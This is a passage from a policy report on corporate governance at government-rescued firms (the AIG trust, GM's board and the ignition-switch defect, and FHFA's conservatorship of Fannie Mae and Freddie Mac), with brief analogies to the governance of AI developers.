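He was right about the missing requirement and mostly wrong about the definition. The agreement's opening recitals use "Treasury" as short for the United States Treasury and have a separate term for the department. Under Section 1.01, a trust for the Treasury's sole benefit is one whose money goes to the general fund. These provisions support the trustees' view that they served the public purse, not the Treasury secretary, but leave open whether the public purse's "best interests" are purely financial.

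Verret also criticized section 3.05(b), under which trustees did not have to offer AIG, the New York Fed or the Treasury any business opportunity that came their way. In theory, a trustee could learn of a promising investment through the job and secretly take it. Verret later acknowledged that ordinary companies sometimes waive this duty too, although the practice is controversial. The waiver probably helped recruit people who still had jobs in business, like Foshee, but it was odd in an arrangement designed to avoid conflicts of interest.

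Verret also thought sections 3.03(a) and 3.03(d) gave the trustees the most generous protection from lawsuits he had seen. He and Foshee argued at the hearing about whether Delaware would allow a company to give its directors as much protection. The text supports Verret on one point. Section 3.03(a) protected trustees from liability only if they acted in good faith, but section 3.03(d) reimbursed their losses and legal costs as long as they had no reasonable cause to think they were breaking the law. A trustee who acted lawfully but in bad faith could therefore lose in court and still recover the cost from the trust, which held its assets for the public.

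The vagueness that Verret disliked would also have protected a trustee who wanted AIG to take fewer risks than its other owners liked. The stock held by Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has no claim on profits, so its trustees have no investment to maximise.

The New York Fed maintained that the trustees were independent. Its *AIG Credit Facility Trust Frequently Asked Questions* said they had "absolute discretion and control" over the stock and described them as free from political and financial pressure. Its *Brief of Amicus Curiae Federal Reserve Bank of New York* (2015) argued that the trust was set up out of prudence, not to evade a legal limit, and that the trustees had worked independently. Paul Engelmayer, a federal judge in New York, had accepted much of this in 2012, citing the trustees' discretion over votes, the bar on electing New York Fed officials, and the rule that the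 trustees had to use their own judgment even when the New York Fed gave them information.

Another federal judge, Thomas Wheeler, reached the opposite conclusion in 2015. He noted that the New York Fed had set up the trust, chosen trustees with close ties to the Fed and stayed in constant contact with them. He also considered the chief executive the government had picked and the hundreds of advisers working on AIG's premises.

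The two judges gave weight to different things. The agreement left the trustees free to vote as they wished, and nobody showed that the New York Fed dictated a vote for a particular director. But the trustees depended on the New York Fed for much of their information. It had about 15 officials at AIG full time, and its representatives attended nearly every board meeting, while the trustees attended none. As lender, the New York Fed also had influence that did not depend on the trust's votes, so the trustees could vote independently without making AIG independent of the government.

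### What the trustees did with their votes

In *Statement of the Trustees of the AIG Credit Facility Trust*, presented to the House committee in May 2009, Considine, Feldberg and Foshee (2009) called themselves representatives of the majority shareholder and said they served the interests of both the Treasury and taxpayers. They refused to become "a shadow board or a shadow management team" because they thought good directors and managers would not work under one. The agreement barred them from joining the board or running the company, so they concentrated on choosing the people who would.

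The trustees did press management on some matters. After AIG's bonuses caused public anger, they asked Edward Liddy, the chief executive, for a company-wide pay plan by the end of the year and quarterly progress reports. They wanted pay to reward long-term value and not "undue risk-taking". They also reviewed AIG's financial controls with its auditors and discussed a restructuring plan intended to repay taxpayers and reduce the danger AIG posed to the economy. These requests made AIG safer for outsiders, but they also protected the government's investment. The trustees described no case in which they had asked AIG to give up value for the public's sake.

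Congress also watched the investment closely. Darrell Issa (2009), the committee's senior Republican, wrote to the trustees in July after a jury verdict went against AIG. He cited *Time* magazine's comment that the company and its taxpayer owners could lose another $4 billion.

The trustees' main effect was on who sat on the board. By the time they testified, they had proposed five new candidates. After the 2010 annual meeting, trust nominees held 11 of the 13 seats. Three of the 11, George Miles, Morris Offit and Suzanne Nora Johnson, had been on the board when it accepted the rescue, and they were still there in 2013.

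The Treasury separately appointed two directors of its own in April 2010, after AIG had missed four quarterly dividends on the Treasury's preferred stock. They were Donald Layton, a former head of the broker E*Trade, and Ronald Rittenmeyer, a former head of the technology company EDS (Insurance Journal, 2010). AIG's directors had interviewed both men first, according to ProgramBusiness' *Treasury to appoint two new board members to AIG*. The two men and the trust's eleven nominees appear to have made up the whole board. Allison expected the pair to help AIG "de-lever, de-risk, pay back taxpayers". Layton left in 2012 to become chief executive of Freddie Mac, another company under government control.

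It is less clear whether the new board changed AIG. The law professor Nicola Sharpe, whom the New Bagehot Project quotes, argued that electing respected directors might reassure the public without fixing the poor monitoring that had contributed to corporate failures.

The trustees' most contentious vote was on AIG's shares, at the annual meeting of June 30, 2009. The trust could not convert its preferred stock unless AIG had enough unissued common shares. The board proposed raising the limit on common shares to 9.225 billion. Under a court order, only the common shareholders could vote on that proposal, and they rejected it. The board also proposed merging every 20 shares into one, to keep the share price above the New York Stock Exchange's $1 minimum. The trust could vote on the merger of shares, which passed.

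The share merger cut the shares in issue from about 3 billion to about 150 million, while the limit stayed at 5 billion. That left about 4.85 billion shares available to issue, more than enough for the trust to convert. The second vote thus gave the trust the capacity that the common shareholders had refused it. Starr International, one of AIG's largest shareholders, had voted for the merger and later sued over it.

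In September 2010, AIG agreed to a plan to repay the New York Fed and convert the government's stock. A committee of outside directors had negotiated the plan with the government, and the trustees took part. On January 14, 2011, AIG paid off the loan, and the trust closed after passing nearly 563 million common shares to the Treasury. The trustees do not seem to have carried out their own plan for selling the shares, which the Treasury sold for about $17.6 billion.

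### Starr International against the United States

Maurice Greenberg, who had run AIG until 2005, controlled Starr. In November 2011, Starr filed two lawsuits over the rescue, one in New York against the New York Fed and one in Washington against the United States.

In the New York suit, Starr argued that the New York Fed had controlled AIG and had harmed its other shareholders in breach of its fiduciary duty. Engelmayer dismissed the case in November 2012, finding that the New York Fed neither held a majority of the shares nor actually controlled the company. He also held that federal law overrode Delaware's fiduciary rules, because enforcing them would have interfered with the New York Fed's work. An appeals court agreed in 2014. These rulings fit Kahan and Rock's warning that federal ownership pushes Delaware's protections aside without replacing them.

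In Washington, Starr argued under the Constitution that the government had either taken AIG's equity without fair payment or made an illegal exaction, meaning a demand the law did not allow. More than 274,000 shareholders joined the suit, which sought over $40 billion. Wheeler (2015) decided the case, *Starr International Company, Inc. v. United States*, after a 37-day trial.

Wheeler found for the shareholders on the illegal exaction claim. He held that the law on emergency lending let the Federal Reserve charge interest but not take ownership of the borrower. He rejected the government's defence that AIG's board had agreed to the terms, because the directors' only alternative had been bankruptcy. He also thought AIG had been treated much worse than other troubled firms, since it was charged 12 percent interest when others paid about 3.5 percent. But he awarded the shareholders nothing,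 because without the loan AIG would have gone bankrupt and their shares would have been worthless. Starr also lost its claim over the share merger, because Wheeler found that the merger's main purpose had been to keep AIG on the stock exchange.

Both sides appealed, and in May 2017 the appeals court threw out the finding of an illegal exaction without deciding whether the government had broken the law. Chief Judge Prost reasoned that AIG had issued the new equity, so any injury was to AIG. Its shareholders had lost only through their stake in the company, so the claim belonged to AIG alone. One judge, Evan Wallach, would also have held that the Federal Reserve had the power to take equity. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2018, according to SCOTUSblog's *Starr International Company Inc. v. United States*.

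AIG could have brought the claim itself, but its board decided against it in January 2013. According to the ruling, quoted in Jurist's *Appeals court upholds AIG bailout* (2017), AIG "has exercised its business judgment and declined to prosecute this lawsuit".

### The board's decision of January 2013

In September 2012, Starr asked AIG's directors to take over its claims against the government or at least let Starr pursue them in AIG's name. Delaware's rules on such suits required this request. Any money from the claims would go to AIG.

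This was a hard test of the directors' loyalty. Starr accused the government of abusing its power as controlling shareholder, and the twelve directors judging that accusation included some whom the government's trust had nominated, as well as Rittenmeyer, whom the Treasury had appointed. If the claims had merit, the directors' duty to AIG might require them to sue the government that had put some of them on the board. The government could no longer remove them, however, because the Treasury had sold its last AIG shares a month earlier.

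AIG's *Form 8-K* (2013) includes a letter from the board's lawyers that describes the arguments the board received and how it examined them. Starr, the Treasury, the Justice Department and the New York Fed sent the board three rounds of written arguments, totaling 184 pages, with more than 3,000 pages of exhibits. A committee of three outside directors prepared questions. The lawyers consulted a constitutional scholar, a Harvard expert on financial regulation and a firm of economists. On January 9, Starr's counsel spoke for 45 minutes and counsel for the Treasury and the New York Fed for 30 minutes each, followed by replies and questions.

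The lawyers put Starr's chances of winning at no more than 20 percent, give or take 5 points. The size of any award mattered just as much. News reports put the claim at $25 billion, and a 20 percent chance of winning that much is worth $5 billion on paper. The economists thought a realistic award would be far smaller. Before the rescue, investors had expected AIG to go bankrupt, so 79.9 percent of its equity had been worth little. A court would also subtract the value of the loan, and AIG would have to share the award with Starr's lawyers and the shareholders suing for themselves.

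AIG might have had to pay for any award it won, because it had promised in the loan agreement to cover the legal costs of the United States and the New York Fed and any judgment against them. The law may have limited that promise. The government also claimed that if Starr won, AIG would no longer be able to set billions of dollars in tax losses against future profits.

Other reasons concerned AIG's reputation. It was running a television and newspaper campaign to thank Americans for the rescue, and politicians had attacked it merely for considering a lawsuit. During the meeting, at least one state insurance regulator called to recommend strongly against joining the suit because it could harm customers. Some directors thought that "a deal is a deal". The chief executive, Robert Benmosche, said suing was not the right thing to do.

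The board unanimously refused Starr's request. It then voted again, also unanimously, without the three directors who had served in September 2008, since they would have been judging their own decision to accept the loan. The letter mentions no separate vote without Rittenmeyer or the trust's nominees. Starr had not accused any director of a personal interest in the matter, and Starr's lawyer announced he would not sue the board. Later that year, the court dismissed the claims made on AIG's behalf.

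Wheeler found that the government had acted illegally, contrary to the view of the board's lawyers. But he awarded no money, as the economists' reasoning implied he might, which supported the board's financial judgment. AIG's interests and the government's favored the same decision, so a board with no government-appointed directors could easily have made it too. We can therefore learn little from the episode about whether the directors felt loyal to the government.

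AIG's board counted the goodwill of regulators, politicians and customers as part of the company's interest, and protecting it was a legitimate business reason not to sue the government. Goodwill could also give the directors of a rescued AI developer a reason to accept strict testing, even after the company had recovered, as AIG had by 2013. But the more they gave up for goodwill, the stronger their reason would need to be. If AIG's lawyers had estimated an 80 percent chance of winning $25 billion, the board would have been giving up about $20 billion in expected winnings to stay on good terms with the government, and it would have needed a much better reason.

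## Did public ownership of General Motors change how its board treated safety?

General Motors is a more direct test than an insurer of how government-appointed directors handle safety, because a carmaker's mistakes can kill people who own none of its shares. The Treasury chose ten of GM's thirteen directors and held shares in the company from July 2009 to December 2013. Throughout that time, people were driving GM cars with a faulty ignition switch that could cut the engine and disable the airbags, but nobody told the board about it until February 2014.

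### Who chose the board

GM filed for bankruptcy on June 1, 2009, the day after officials published the terms for its successor. According to the U.S. Treasury's *Obama Administration Auto Restructuring Initiative General Motors Restructuring* (2009), the union retirees' health-care trust could name one director but could not vote its shares, so the Treasury's majority stake gave it almost three-quarters of the remaining votes.

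Six of the old board's twelve members stayed, including the chief executive, Fritz Henderson, and seven new people joined. The new chairman was Edward Whitacre, a former head of AT&T. Reliable Plant's *General Motors names five to board of directors* lists the backgrounds of other newcomers. Among the Treasury's choices, Daniel Akerson and David Bonderman came from private equity, Robert Krebs had run a railway and Patricia Russo had run a maker of telecoms equipment. None of the four had made a career in cars, though Krebs would have known something about safety from running a railway.

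The Treasury's hands-off rules for its stakes applied only after it had provided the money. Before that, it could replace a board and set conditions to protect taxpayers, promote financial stability and encourage growth. Afterwards, the core matters on which it would vote were the election of directors, changes to charters or bylaws, mergers, liquidations, large asset sales and large issues of stock, according to a statement quoted in *How Did Treasury Vote Its Citigroup Shares?* (2010).

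Safety was not among the aims or the core matters. Under these rules, the Treasury's best chance to ask for safer cars was before July 2009, when it could make them a condition of the money. Consumer advocates told Congress that a government with a controlling stake should not invest passively but should use its power as an owner for public purposes, including consumer and environmental protection.

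### How hands-off was the Treasury?

The new board's first big dispute was over Opel, GM's main European subsidiary. The German government wanted GM to sell a majority of Opel to Magna, a Canadian parts maker, and a Russian state bank, and offered billions of euros in aid for the sale. GM's directors hesitated in August 2009, agreed to the sale in September and cancelled it on November 3, while Chancellor Angela Merkel was in Washington to address Congress. They had decided that business had improved and that GM needed Opel.

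American officials said they had taken no part in the board's decision not to sell. The board had resisted an allied government that wanted the sale, and the White House had to deal with that government's anger. If the Treasury had been using its directors for diplomacy, it would presumably have preferred the sale.

Four weeks later, Henderson, who had negotiated the sale, resigned after the board grew dissatisfied with the pace of change. The administration again said the board had acted alone. Henderson's predecessor, by contrast, had left at the Treasury's request. Whitacre replaced Henderson, and Akerson succeeded Whitacre in September 2010. Both came from the Treasury's list of directors.

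The Treasury was more involved in decisions about its own money. The Truth About Cars' *The Invisible Hand Of The United States Treasury* (2010) summarises a Reuters investigation into GM's return to the stock market that November. Reuters found that the Treasury made important decisions about the speed and size of the share sale and the fees paid to the banks. The panel that Congress appointed to oversee the bailout thought that the Treasury's hands-off stance conflicted with its goal of recovering taxpayers' money. According to Auto Remarketing's *Congressional Panel*, the Treasury sold 40 percent of its stake in the offering, at a price 26 percent below what it needed to break even. The sale reduced its holding to about a third of the company.

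Members of Congress did not feel bound by the Treasury's rules. GM planned to close eleven plants and idle three more, and each closure affected some member's constituents. Barney Frank took his complaint about a warehouse directly to the chief executive. The administration had settled one such question in advance, when GM promised to build a new small car in an idle American factory. This was meant to raise the American-made share of GM's domestic sales from about 66 percent to more than 70 percent.

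Different parts of the government pushed GM in opposite directions on dealerships. In early 2009 the Treasury's auto team told GM that it was closing them too slowly, the bailout's special inspector general later found. GM then gave notice to well over a thousand dealers. Dealers complained to their representatives, and in December Congress passed a law that let them challenge the closures in arbitration. In March 2010 GM offered to take back 661 dealers.

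Politicians did not need the government's directors to get what they wanted from GM. They could phone the chief executive, who might give way to avoid a conflict, or pass a law, which the board had to obey. These episodes show little sign that the directors the Treasury chose acted as its agents. They seem to have run GM as a business, as the Treasury had asked.

### The ignition switch

The defective ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other small cars turned too easily, so a bump or a heavy key ring could move it from "run" to "accessory". The engine then stopped, the driver lost power steering and power brakes, and the airbags would not inflate in a crash.

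After the recalls began, GM hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why they had taken so long. Valukas (2014), in *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls*, told a Senate subcommittee that his team had interviewed more than 230 witnesses and collected over 41 million documents. A single engineer had approved a switch far below GM's own specification. In 2004 and 2005, other engineers knew that the cars stalled but not that the airbags stopped working too. They treated the stalling as an inconvenience and debated whether repairs were worth the cost.

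In 2006 the same engineer strengthened the switch without changing its part number. Because the old and new switches appeared identical, investigators could not understand why older Cobalts had so many more airbag failures than newer ones. The engineer later told GM's safety engineers that he had never changed the switch.

| Date | The defect | GM's owner and board |
|---|---|---|
| 2004–2006 | Engineers debate repairs on cost; one of them quietly changes the switch | Old GM, without government shares |
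| 2007 | GM staff notice airbag failures; people outside GM connect them with the switch | Old GM |
| 2010 | Outside lawyers warn that a jury might award punitive damages | Treasury holds a majority until November; the board creates a risk committee and a chief risk officer |
| 2011 | Staff know there is a pattern and suspect the switch | Treasury holds under a third; the general auditor takes over the risk officer's job |
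| 2012 | Another law firm links the switch to the airbags | The board abolishes the risk committee |
| 2013 | A victim's expert finds the altered part; the executives who decide on recalls ask for more data | Treasury sells its last shares in December |
| February 2014 | First recall | The board hears of the switch |

The government became an owner after GM had designed the switch and sold most of the affected cars, so the directors it appointed did not cause the defect, but they oversaw the company during the years when it should have found it.

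In his report to GM's board, Valukas concluded that no committee of directors was responsible for all safety matters and that the board's system did not require staff to tell directors about serious defects. The Delaware judge Sam Glasscock set out these findings in *In re General Motors Company Derivative Litigation* (2015), his ruling on a shareholders' suit against the directors. According to the ruling, the directors received plenty of information about quality, including warranty costs per vehicle, customer satisfaction surveys and summaries of complaint letters. The litigation reports they received did not mention ignition switches or airbags.

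The legal department's settlement rules helped keep the ignition switch problem from reaching the general counsel and the board. Lawyers below the general counsel could settle a claim for up to $5 million. In 2013, GM's outside lawyers in a fatal crash case warned that a jury would almost certainly find the switch unreasonably dangerous. GM settled the case for $5 million, so the settlement did not need the general counsel's approval, and neither he nor the board learned of the warning.

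The directors did try to improve how they learned about risk. They set up a Finance and Risk Committee in August 2010, while the Treasury still held a majority of GM's shares. By April 2011 it had five members, four chosen by the Treasury in 2009 and one chosen by the union trust. Its charter required it to review whether information about risk moved up through the company promptly. In October 2010 the new risk officer, Grant Fitz, told the committee that GM had lacked "a consistent and structured approach" to managing important risks.

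Fitz's team drew up a list of 25 top risks. One was "quality", which it defined as major or chronic product problems that led to a large recall, expense and bad publicity. This definition covered harm to GM and would not have captured deaths that GM had not yet connected with a defect. Slides for a committee meeting in March 2012 did list the death or injury of customers among the events that could trigger this risk. They named the people who were to reduce it and listed the action required from management or the board as "none". Five months later the board abolished the committee and gave its work to the audit committee.

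Bill Vlasic (2014) of the New York Times spoke to current and former directors and to GM officials for *G.M.'s Board Is Seen as Slow in Reacting to Safety Crisis*. He reported that the board rarely discussed safety beyond periodic reviews of product quality. The last such review before the recall, in October 2013, dealt mostly with how GM's cars did in consumer polls. Documents given to Congress and regulators showed one meeting at which the directors discussed safety at more length, in connection with crash tests of the Chevrolet Volt, a hybrid car that had become a political controversy.

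In February 2014 the directors still handled the first recall as routine. Theodore Solso, who had become chairman the month before, told Vlasic he could not remember the specifics. "Yes, we should have known earlier," he said. Eight of the fourteen directors then in office had joined in July 2009, and the Treasury had chosen six of them. Just Auto reported that February that two of the six, Bonderman and Krebs, would leave in June.

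Some critics did not accept that senior people had known so little. The Center for Auto Safety's *CAS Letter to GM Investigator Anton Valukas re* (2014) accused Valukas of leaving out documents that showed GM's top managers regarded stalling as a safety defect. GM was paying him, and his firm had worked for it before. The criticism concerns GM's managers more than its outside directors, but the directors' ignorance is a weak defence because they had designed the system that kept them ignorant.

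GM at first linked 13 deaths to the ignition switch, and it set up a fund for victims. The fund's final figures were 4,343 claims received and 399 accepted, for 124 deaths and 275 injuries, according to the Los Angeles Times' *GM ignition switch fund pays out $594.5 million* (2015). Those totals include crashes from before and after the government's rescue. Autoblog (2015) pointed out that the fund's lawyers did no technical evaluation of the crashes and disregarded any negligence by the driver. In 61 percent of accepted claims there was another possible factor, such as drinking or an unworn seatbelt. The 124 deaths therefore met a looser standard than proof that the switch caused them.

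### Why the directors won in court

Shareholders sued the directors on GM's behalf to recover some of what the recalls had cost the company. They claimed that the directors had breached their oversight duty, which requires directors to set up and heed a system for reporting a company's central risks, because the board had no way of learning about the faulty ignition switch. They did not claim that the directors knew about it.

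The shareholders had not first asked the board to bring the case itself. They therefore had to show that a majority of the eleven directors they counted on the board could not have judged the request fairly, because those directors faced a substantial likelihood of personal liability. The shareholders named seven. GM's charter protected directors from paying damages for carelessness, so liability had to rest on bad faith. Directors fail at oversight in bad faith if they make no attempt to set up a reporting system, or if they have one and consciously ignore signs that it is failing.

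Glasscock dismissed the case in June 2015. The plaintiffs had described a risk committee, a risk officer, a list of top risks and regular presentations on quality. In his view, they were complaining that GM should have had a better system, not that it had none. They had not identified any warning to the board that the system was failing. He said the facts might raise doubts about whether the directors had been negligent, but even gross negligence would not have been enough.

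The plaintiffs also pointed to the board's decisions to merge the risk officer's job with the auditor's and to close the risk committee. Glasscock treated those as ordinary business decisions. He added that the plaintiffs had not claimed the company would have avoided any of the damage if the risk officer had kept his separate job.

The Delaware Supreme Court's *In Re General Motors Company* (2016) upheld his decision the day after hearing the appeal. The Race to the Bottom's *The Management Friendly Nature of Delaware Courts* criticised the ruling for leaving directors with no duty to create a better reporting system, and compared boards like GM's to ostriches. That criticism seems fair, because a director who had asked too few questions was safer in court than one who had asked, received an alarming answer and done nothing.

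The ruling did not depend on how these directors had joined the board. The same low legal standard applied to the Treasury's choices as to any other directors, and the Treasury had not required more of them.

### Did the owner go easy on its own carmaker?

The government that owned most of GM also regulated the safety of its cars and of its competitors' cars. The Treasury held the shares, and the regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, was part of the Department of Transportation, but both departments answered to the President. Critics feared that the regulator would treat GM gently and its rivals harshly.

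Toyota recalled millions of cars in late 2009 and early 2010 after reports of unintended acceleration. In February 2010 Ray LaHood, the transportation secretary, advised owners of the recalled cars to stop driving them, then withdrew the remark. Some commentators in the United States and Japan noted that the US government was the majority owner of General Motors, Toyota's biggest American competitor. The federal auto safety regulator fined Toyota $48.8 million that year for reporting defects too late.

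The regulator also asked NASA to investigate whether Toyota's electronics were to blame. After ten months of work, NASA's engineers reported in February 2011 that they had found no electronic fault capable of causing the dangerous acceleration. The known causes were pedals that stuck and floor mats that trapped them. NASA did not examine officials' motives, but the government published this finding, which was good news for Toyota, while it still owned about a third of GM. That is hard to reconcile with a campaign against a competitor. The regulator also had good reason to pursue Toyota, which admitted in 2014 that it had misled customers about both mechanical problems and agreed to pay $1.2 billion.

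Critics accused the regulator of protecting GM over the Volt. In May 2011 the regulator crashed a Volt into a pole in a test, and about three weeks later the car caught fire in storage. The public heard about the fire in November, when the regulator opened a formal investigation. House Republicans held a hearing in January 2012 to ask why this had taken so long, and whether the government's shares in GM and its enthusiasm for electric cars had contributed to the delay. David Strickland, the head of the regulator, said his staff had needed the time to establish the cause. The investigation, which had ended before the hearing, found no pattern of defects and no reason to think the Volt more likely than a petrol car to catch fire after a crash. By then GM had offered owners a stronger structure around the battery.

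The hearing showed that the regulator had been slow to tell the public about the fire, but it produced no evidence that anyone had asked for the delay on the Treasury's behalf. Suspicion of the government's stake probably made things harder for GM in this case, since fires in test yards rarely lead to congressional hearings.

The ignition switch defect is the more serious test of whether the regulator was lenient with GM. According to the regulator's account, which Glasscock quotes, it reviewed data on Cobalt airbags in 2007 and 2010, and both times decided that it lacked the data to open a formal investigation. Private investors owned GM in 2007 and the Treasury owned most of it in 2010, which suggests that ownership was not the reason for the regulator's mistake. GM had failed to tell the regulator about the defect, and in 2015 the Transportation Department's inspector general blamed the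 regulator's poor data and analysis.

In July 2013, while the Treasury still held shares, an official at the regulator emailed GM that it was widely seen as "slow to communicate, slow to act" and needed more chasing than some of its peers. Such blunt criticism suggests that the regulator was not protecting the company. The regulator imposed its maximum fine of $35 million in May 2014, five months after the government's last sale. That timing is weak evidence of a conflict of interest, because the regulator could hardly have punished GM for hiding the defect before learning that it had.

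The government still had a financial incentive to go easy on GM. The company had spent more than $2 billion on the faulty ignition switch by the end of 2015. An owner of a third of the company would have borne about $700 million of a bill that size, and the Treasury was trying to sell its shares at a good price. A government that wanted to keep regulation impartial would do well to separate its roles as owner and regulator more fully than by putting them in different departments.

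### A board without a safety mandate

Public ownership did not visibly change how GM's board treated safety. The board's new risk system measured harm mainly as cost to the company, and it lasted two years in its original form. The larger change came after the scandal, when the Treasury had already sold its shares. The directors began to meet more often and receive regular safety reports, hired their own lawyers and, in June 2014, created a separate risk committee again. Public anger, lawsuits and the regulator affected them more than the government's majority stake.

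GM's case does not rule out that government-appointed directors can make a company safer, because nobody asked these directors to try. The Treasury had told them to make GM profitable so that it could sell its shares. Half of the Treasury's ten choices had sat on the old board, so it is also hard to know how much a more thorough change of directors would have achieved. There was no privately owned GM to compare, and the closest comparison is Toyota, which had no government-appointed directors and concealed defects in the same years.

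The ignition switch also tested whether GM's directors noticed a safety problem more than it tested whose interests they served. Repairing it early would have cost GM much less than the $2 billion it eventually spent, so even a director who wanted only to protect shareholders would have had good reason to press for a recall in 2011, if he had known about the defect. Because an early recall would have saved money, it would not have been a safety priority in the sense this report uses. GM's board never faced the harder case, in which the safer choice loses money, during the government's ownership.

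Under its own rules, the Treasury could have required GM to look for dangers as a condition of the money in 2009. It could have required a committee responsible for safety and a rule that any pattern of deaths be reported directly to that committee, without telling GM what to recall. The regulator, which owned no shares in GM, obtained something similar in a settlement in May 2014. GM agreed to give its employees a quick way to report suspected defects, to send written progress reports on the recall and to meet the regulator every month for a year.

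## What duties do the directors of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac have under conservatorship?

Fannie Mae's directors owe their duties "solely to the conservator, and not to either the company or our stockholders", according to Fannie Mae's *Form 10-K* for 2025. GM's directors owed theirs to all of the company's shareholders, no matter who had chosen the directors. The difference comes from the Housing and Economic Recovery Act, which gave FHFA, the mortgage companies' regulator, powers that the Treasury never had at GM. Congress passed the act less than two months before FHFA used it to take over both mortgage companies as conservator.

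### How the 2008 statute moves a board's powers

The U.S. Code's *Authority over critically undercapitalized regulated entities* lists twelve grounds on which FHFA's director may appoint the agency as conservator, including insolvency, unsafe practices and the company's consent. Both boards consented in September 2008, and the statute protects directors who consent in good faith from suits by shareholders and creditors. A company has 30 days to ask a court to remove the conservator, but neither Fannie Mae nor Freddie Mac did.

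As conservator, FHFA holds the powers of each company's shareholders, officers and directors. It can run the business itself or hand any function back to the directors by regulation or order. FHFA has issued Fannie Mae an order listing what the board may do and instructions listing the decisions FHFA keeps for itself, such as raising an executive's pay.

FHFA has given nothing back to the shareholders. Fannie Mae has held no shareholders' meeting since 2008, and its ordinary shareholders receive no dividends. In a brief to the Supreme Court, the Justice Department (2020) argued that FHFA had also acquired the shareholders' right to sue on the company's behalf. On that reading, shareholders of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac with a claim against FHFA would need the agency to sue itself, whereas Starr could ask AIG's board to bring its claims.

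Under the statute, FHFA as conservator is to make the company sound and solvent and to "preserve and conserve" its assets. It may also take any authorised action that it decides is "in the best interests of the regulated entity or the Agency". The words "or the Agency" allow FHFA to put its own interests first, whereas an ordinary conservator looks after the company in its care. No other federal or state agency may direct FHFA when it acts as conservator, and no court may restrain its use of a conservator's powers.

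Directors therefore owe their duty to FHFA, and through it to whichever interest the agency chooses to favour. If FHFA wanted a measure that helped the public at the shareholders' expense, a director could vote for it without believing that it was good for the company. But the director could not insist on such a measure if FHFA opposed it.

### The profit sweep

Under the original rescue terms, each company paid the Treasury an annual dividend of 10 percent of its liquidation preference, the sum the Treasury would collect ahead of other shareholders if the company closed. The preference began at $1 billion for each company and rose by a dollar for every dollar the company drew from the Treasury. By mid-2012 the two had drawn over $187 billion, so they owed about $19 billion a year in dividends. They often lacked the cash and drew more from the Treasury to pay, which raised the next dividend.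 They had drawn some $26 billion of the $187 billion for this purpose.

On August 17, 2012, FHFA and the Treasury replaced the fixed dividend with what became known as the net worth sweep. Every quarter, each company would pay the Treasury all its net worth above a small reserve, which started at $3 billion, or nothing if its net worth didn't exceed the reserve.

Profits then rose sharply. In 2013 the companies paid $130 billion, compared with $19 billion under the old formula. The Supreme Court's *Collins v. Yellen* (2021) puts the payments for 2013 to 2016 at about $200 billion, at least $124 billion more than under the old terms. All of the excess came from the first two years, since in 2015 and 2016 the companies paid about $16 billion and $15 billion, less than the fixed dividend would have been. The two agencies suspended the cash payments in January 2021, but since then every increase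 in a company's net worth has raised the Treasury's liquidation preference by the same amount.

FHFA signed the 2012 agreement for the companies and the Treasury signed for itself, so the federal government was on both sides of the deal. The companies' boards did not have to approve it. An ordinary controlling shareholder on both sides of a deal would have had to prove that it was entirely fair.

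The government argued that without the sweep, the companies might exhaust the Treasury's support. The cap on that support was due to return at the end of 2012, and if the companies drew on what remained to pay dividends, they would have less for the next housing slump. Shareholders replied that the companies were about to recover and could have built up their own reserves. Two weeks before the announcement, officials had received a report showing that the companies' latest quarterly profits exceeded the 10 percent dividend. The sweep ended the companies' borrowing from the Treasury to pay the Treasury's own dividends, but it also kept them from saving enough to leave government control.

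### What the courts left to shareholders

The investment firm Perry Capital and other shareholders sued. In *Perry Capital v. Mnuchin* (2017), the federal appeals court in Washington held that the law barring courts from restraining the conservator blocked their claims that FHFA had exceeded its powers. Judge Janice Rogers Brown, dissenting, feared that the ruling would end meaningful review of FHFA's actions. The majority answered that shareholders could still claim damages for breach of contract, and it sent part of the contract case back to the trial court.

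The Supreme Court considered a similar challenge in *Collins v. Yellen*. Justice Alito wrote that FHFA may rehabilitate a company in a way that is not in the company's best interests but is "beneficial to the Agency and, by extension, the public it serves". The Court held that FHFA had acted within its powers, and that courts could not undo the sweep, because the agency could reasonably have concluded that it helped people who rely on a stable mortgage market.

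The Court let a public official put outsiders' interests ahead of shareholders' at a company that still had private owners. Delaware law gives a government-appointed director at a company like GM no such freedom. But the Court's reasoning depends on the words "or the Agency", so it would not protect officials at a rescued company unless Congress had given them a similar power.

Shareholders also argued that taking their dividends violated the Constitution's ban on taking property without compensation. In August 2025, a different appeals court upheld the dismissal of one such suit (Orrick, *Federal appellate sides with Fannie and Freddie in shareholder suit*, 2025).

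The contract claim did better. Under the state laws that govern the two companies' shares, a party to a contract must not act arbitrarily or unreasonably in a way that deprives the other side of what it reasonably expected. Shareholders said that FHFA did this by removing any chance of a dividend. The first jury to hear the claim, in 2022, could not agree. On August 14, 2023, a second jury awarded $612.4 million, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) let the verdict stand. Interest raised the judgment to $812 million. The appeals court affirmed it on July 24, 2026, according to Orrick's *D.C. Circuit affirms $812M judgment against FHFA over Net Worth Sweep* (2026), and in October it refused FHFA's request for a rehearing by the full court, Asianet Newsable reported.

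FHFA had argued that the sweep could not be a breach of contract because the Supreme Court had considered it reasonable in *Collins*. The appeals court disagreed in *Fairholme Funds, Inc v. Federal Housing Finance Agency* (FindLaw). *Collins* concerned FHFA's power to impose the sweep, while the jury had to decide whether shareholders should have expected it, and witnesses had called it "unprecedented". An award of damages also left FHFA free to keep the sweep and to impose another.

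The judgment is much smaller than the $151.2 billion that the companies had paid beyond the old dividend by the end of 2022, but the jury was compensating shareholders for a fall in share prices, which their expert put at $1.6 billion on the day of the announcement. One group of shareholders asked to be allowed to seek $48 billion, and the court refused. The defendants were FHFA and the two companies, and no director had to defend the decision.

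The judges added that if FHFA now sold new shares and then imposed a second sweep, the buyers could not call it unprecedented. They also thought that broad discretion gave courts more reason to apply the implied promise of good faith. A government that plans to run a company for a public purpose would therefore be wise to say so precisely before new investors buy in. A conservator at an AI company who delayed a model under a vague power to act in the public interest might owe damages to shareholders who had invested earlier.

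### The dispute over writing down mortgages

Helping homeowners was another public goal that had to be weighed against the conservator's duty to conserve assets. Millions of Americans owed more on their mortgages than their homes were worth. If Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac forgave some of that debt, borrowers would have lower payments and more reason to keep making them, but the companies could never collect the forgiven amount. In January 2012 the Treasury offered to pay the companies between 18 and 63 cents for each dollar they forgave.

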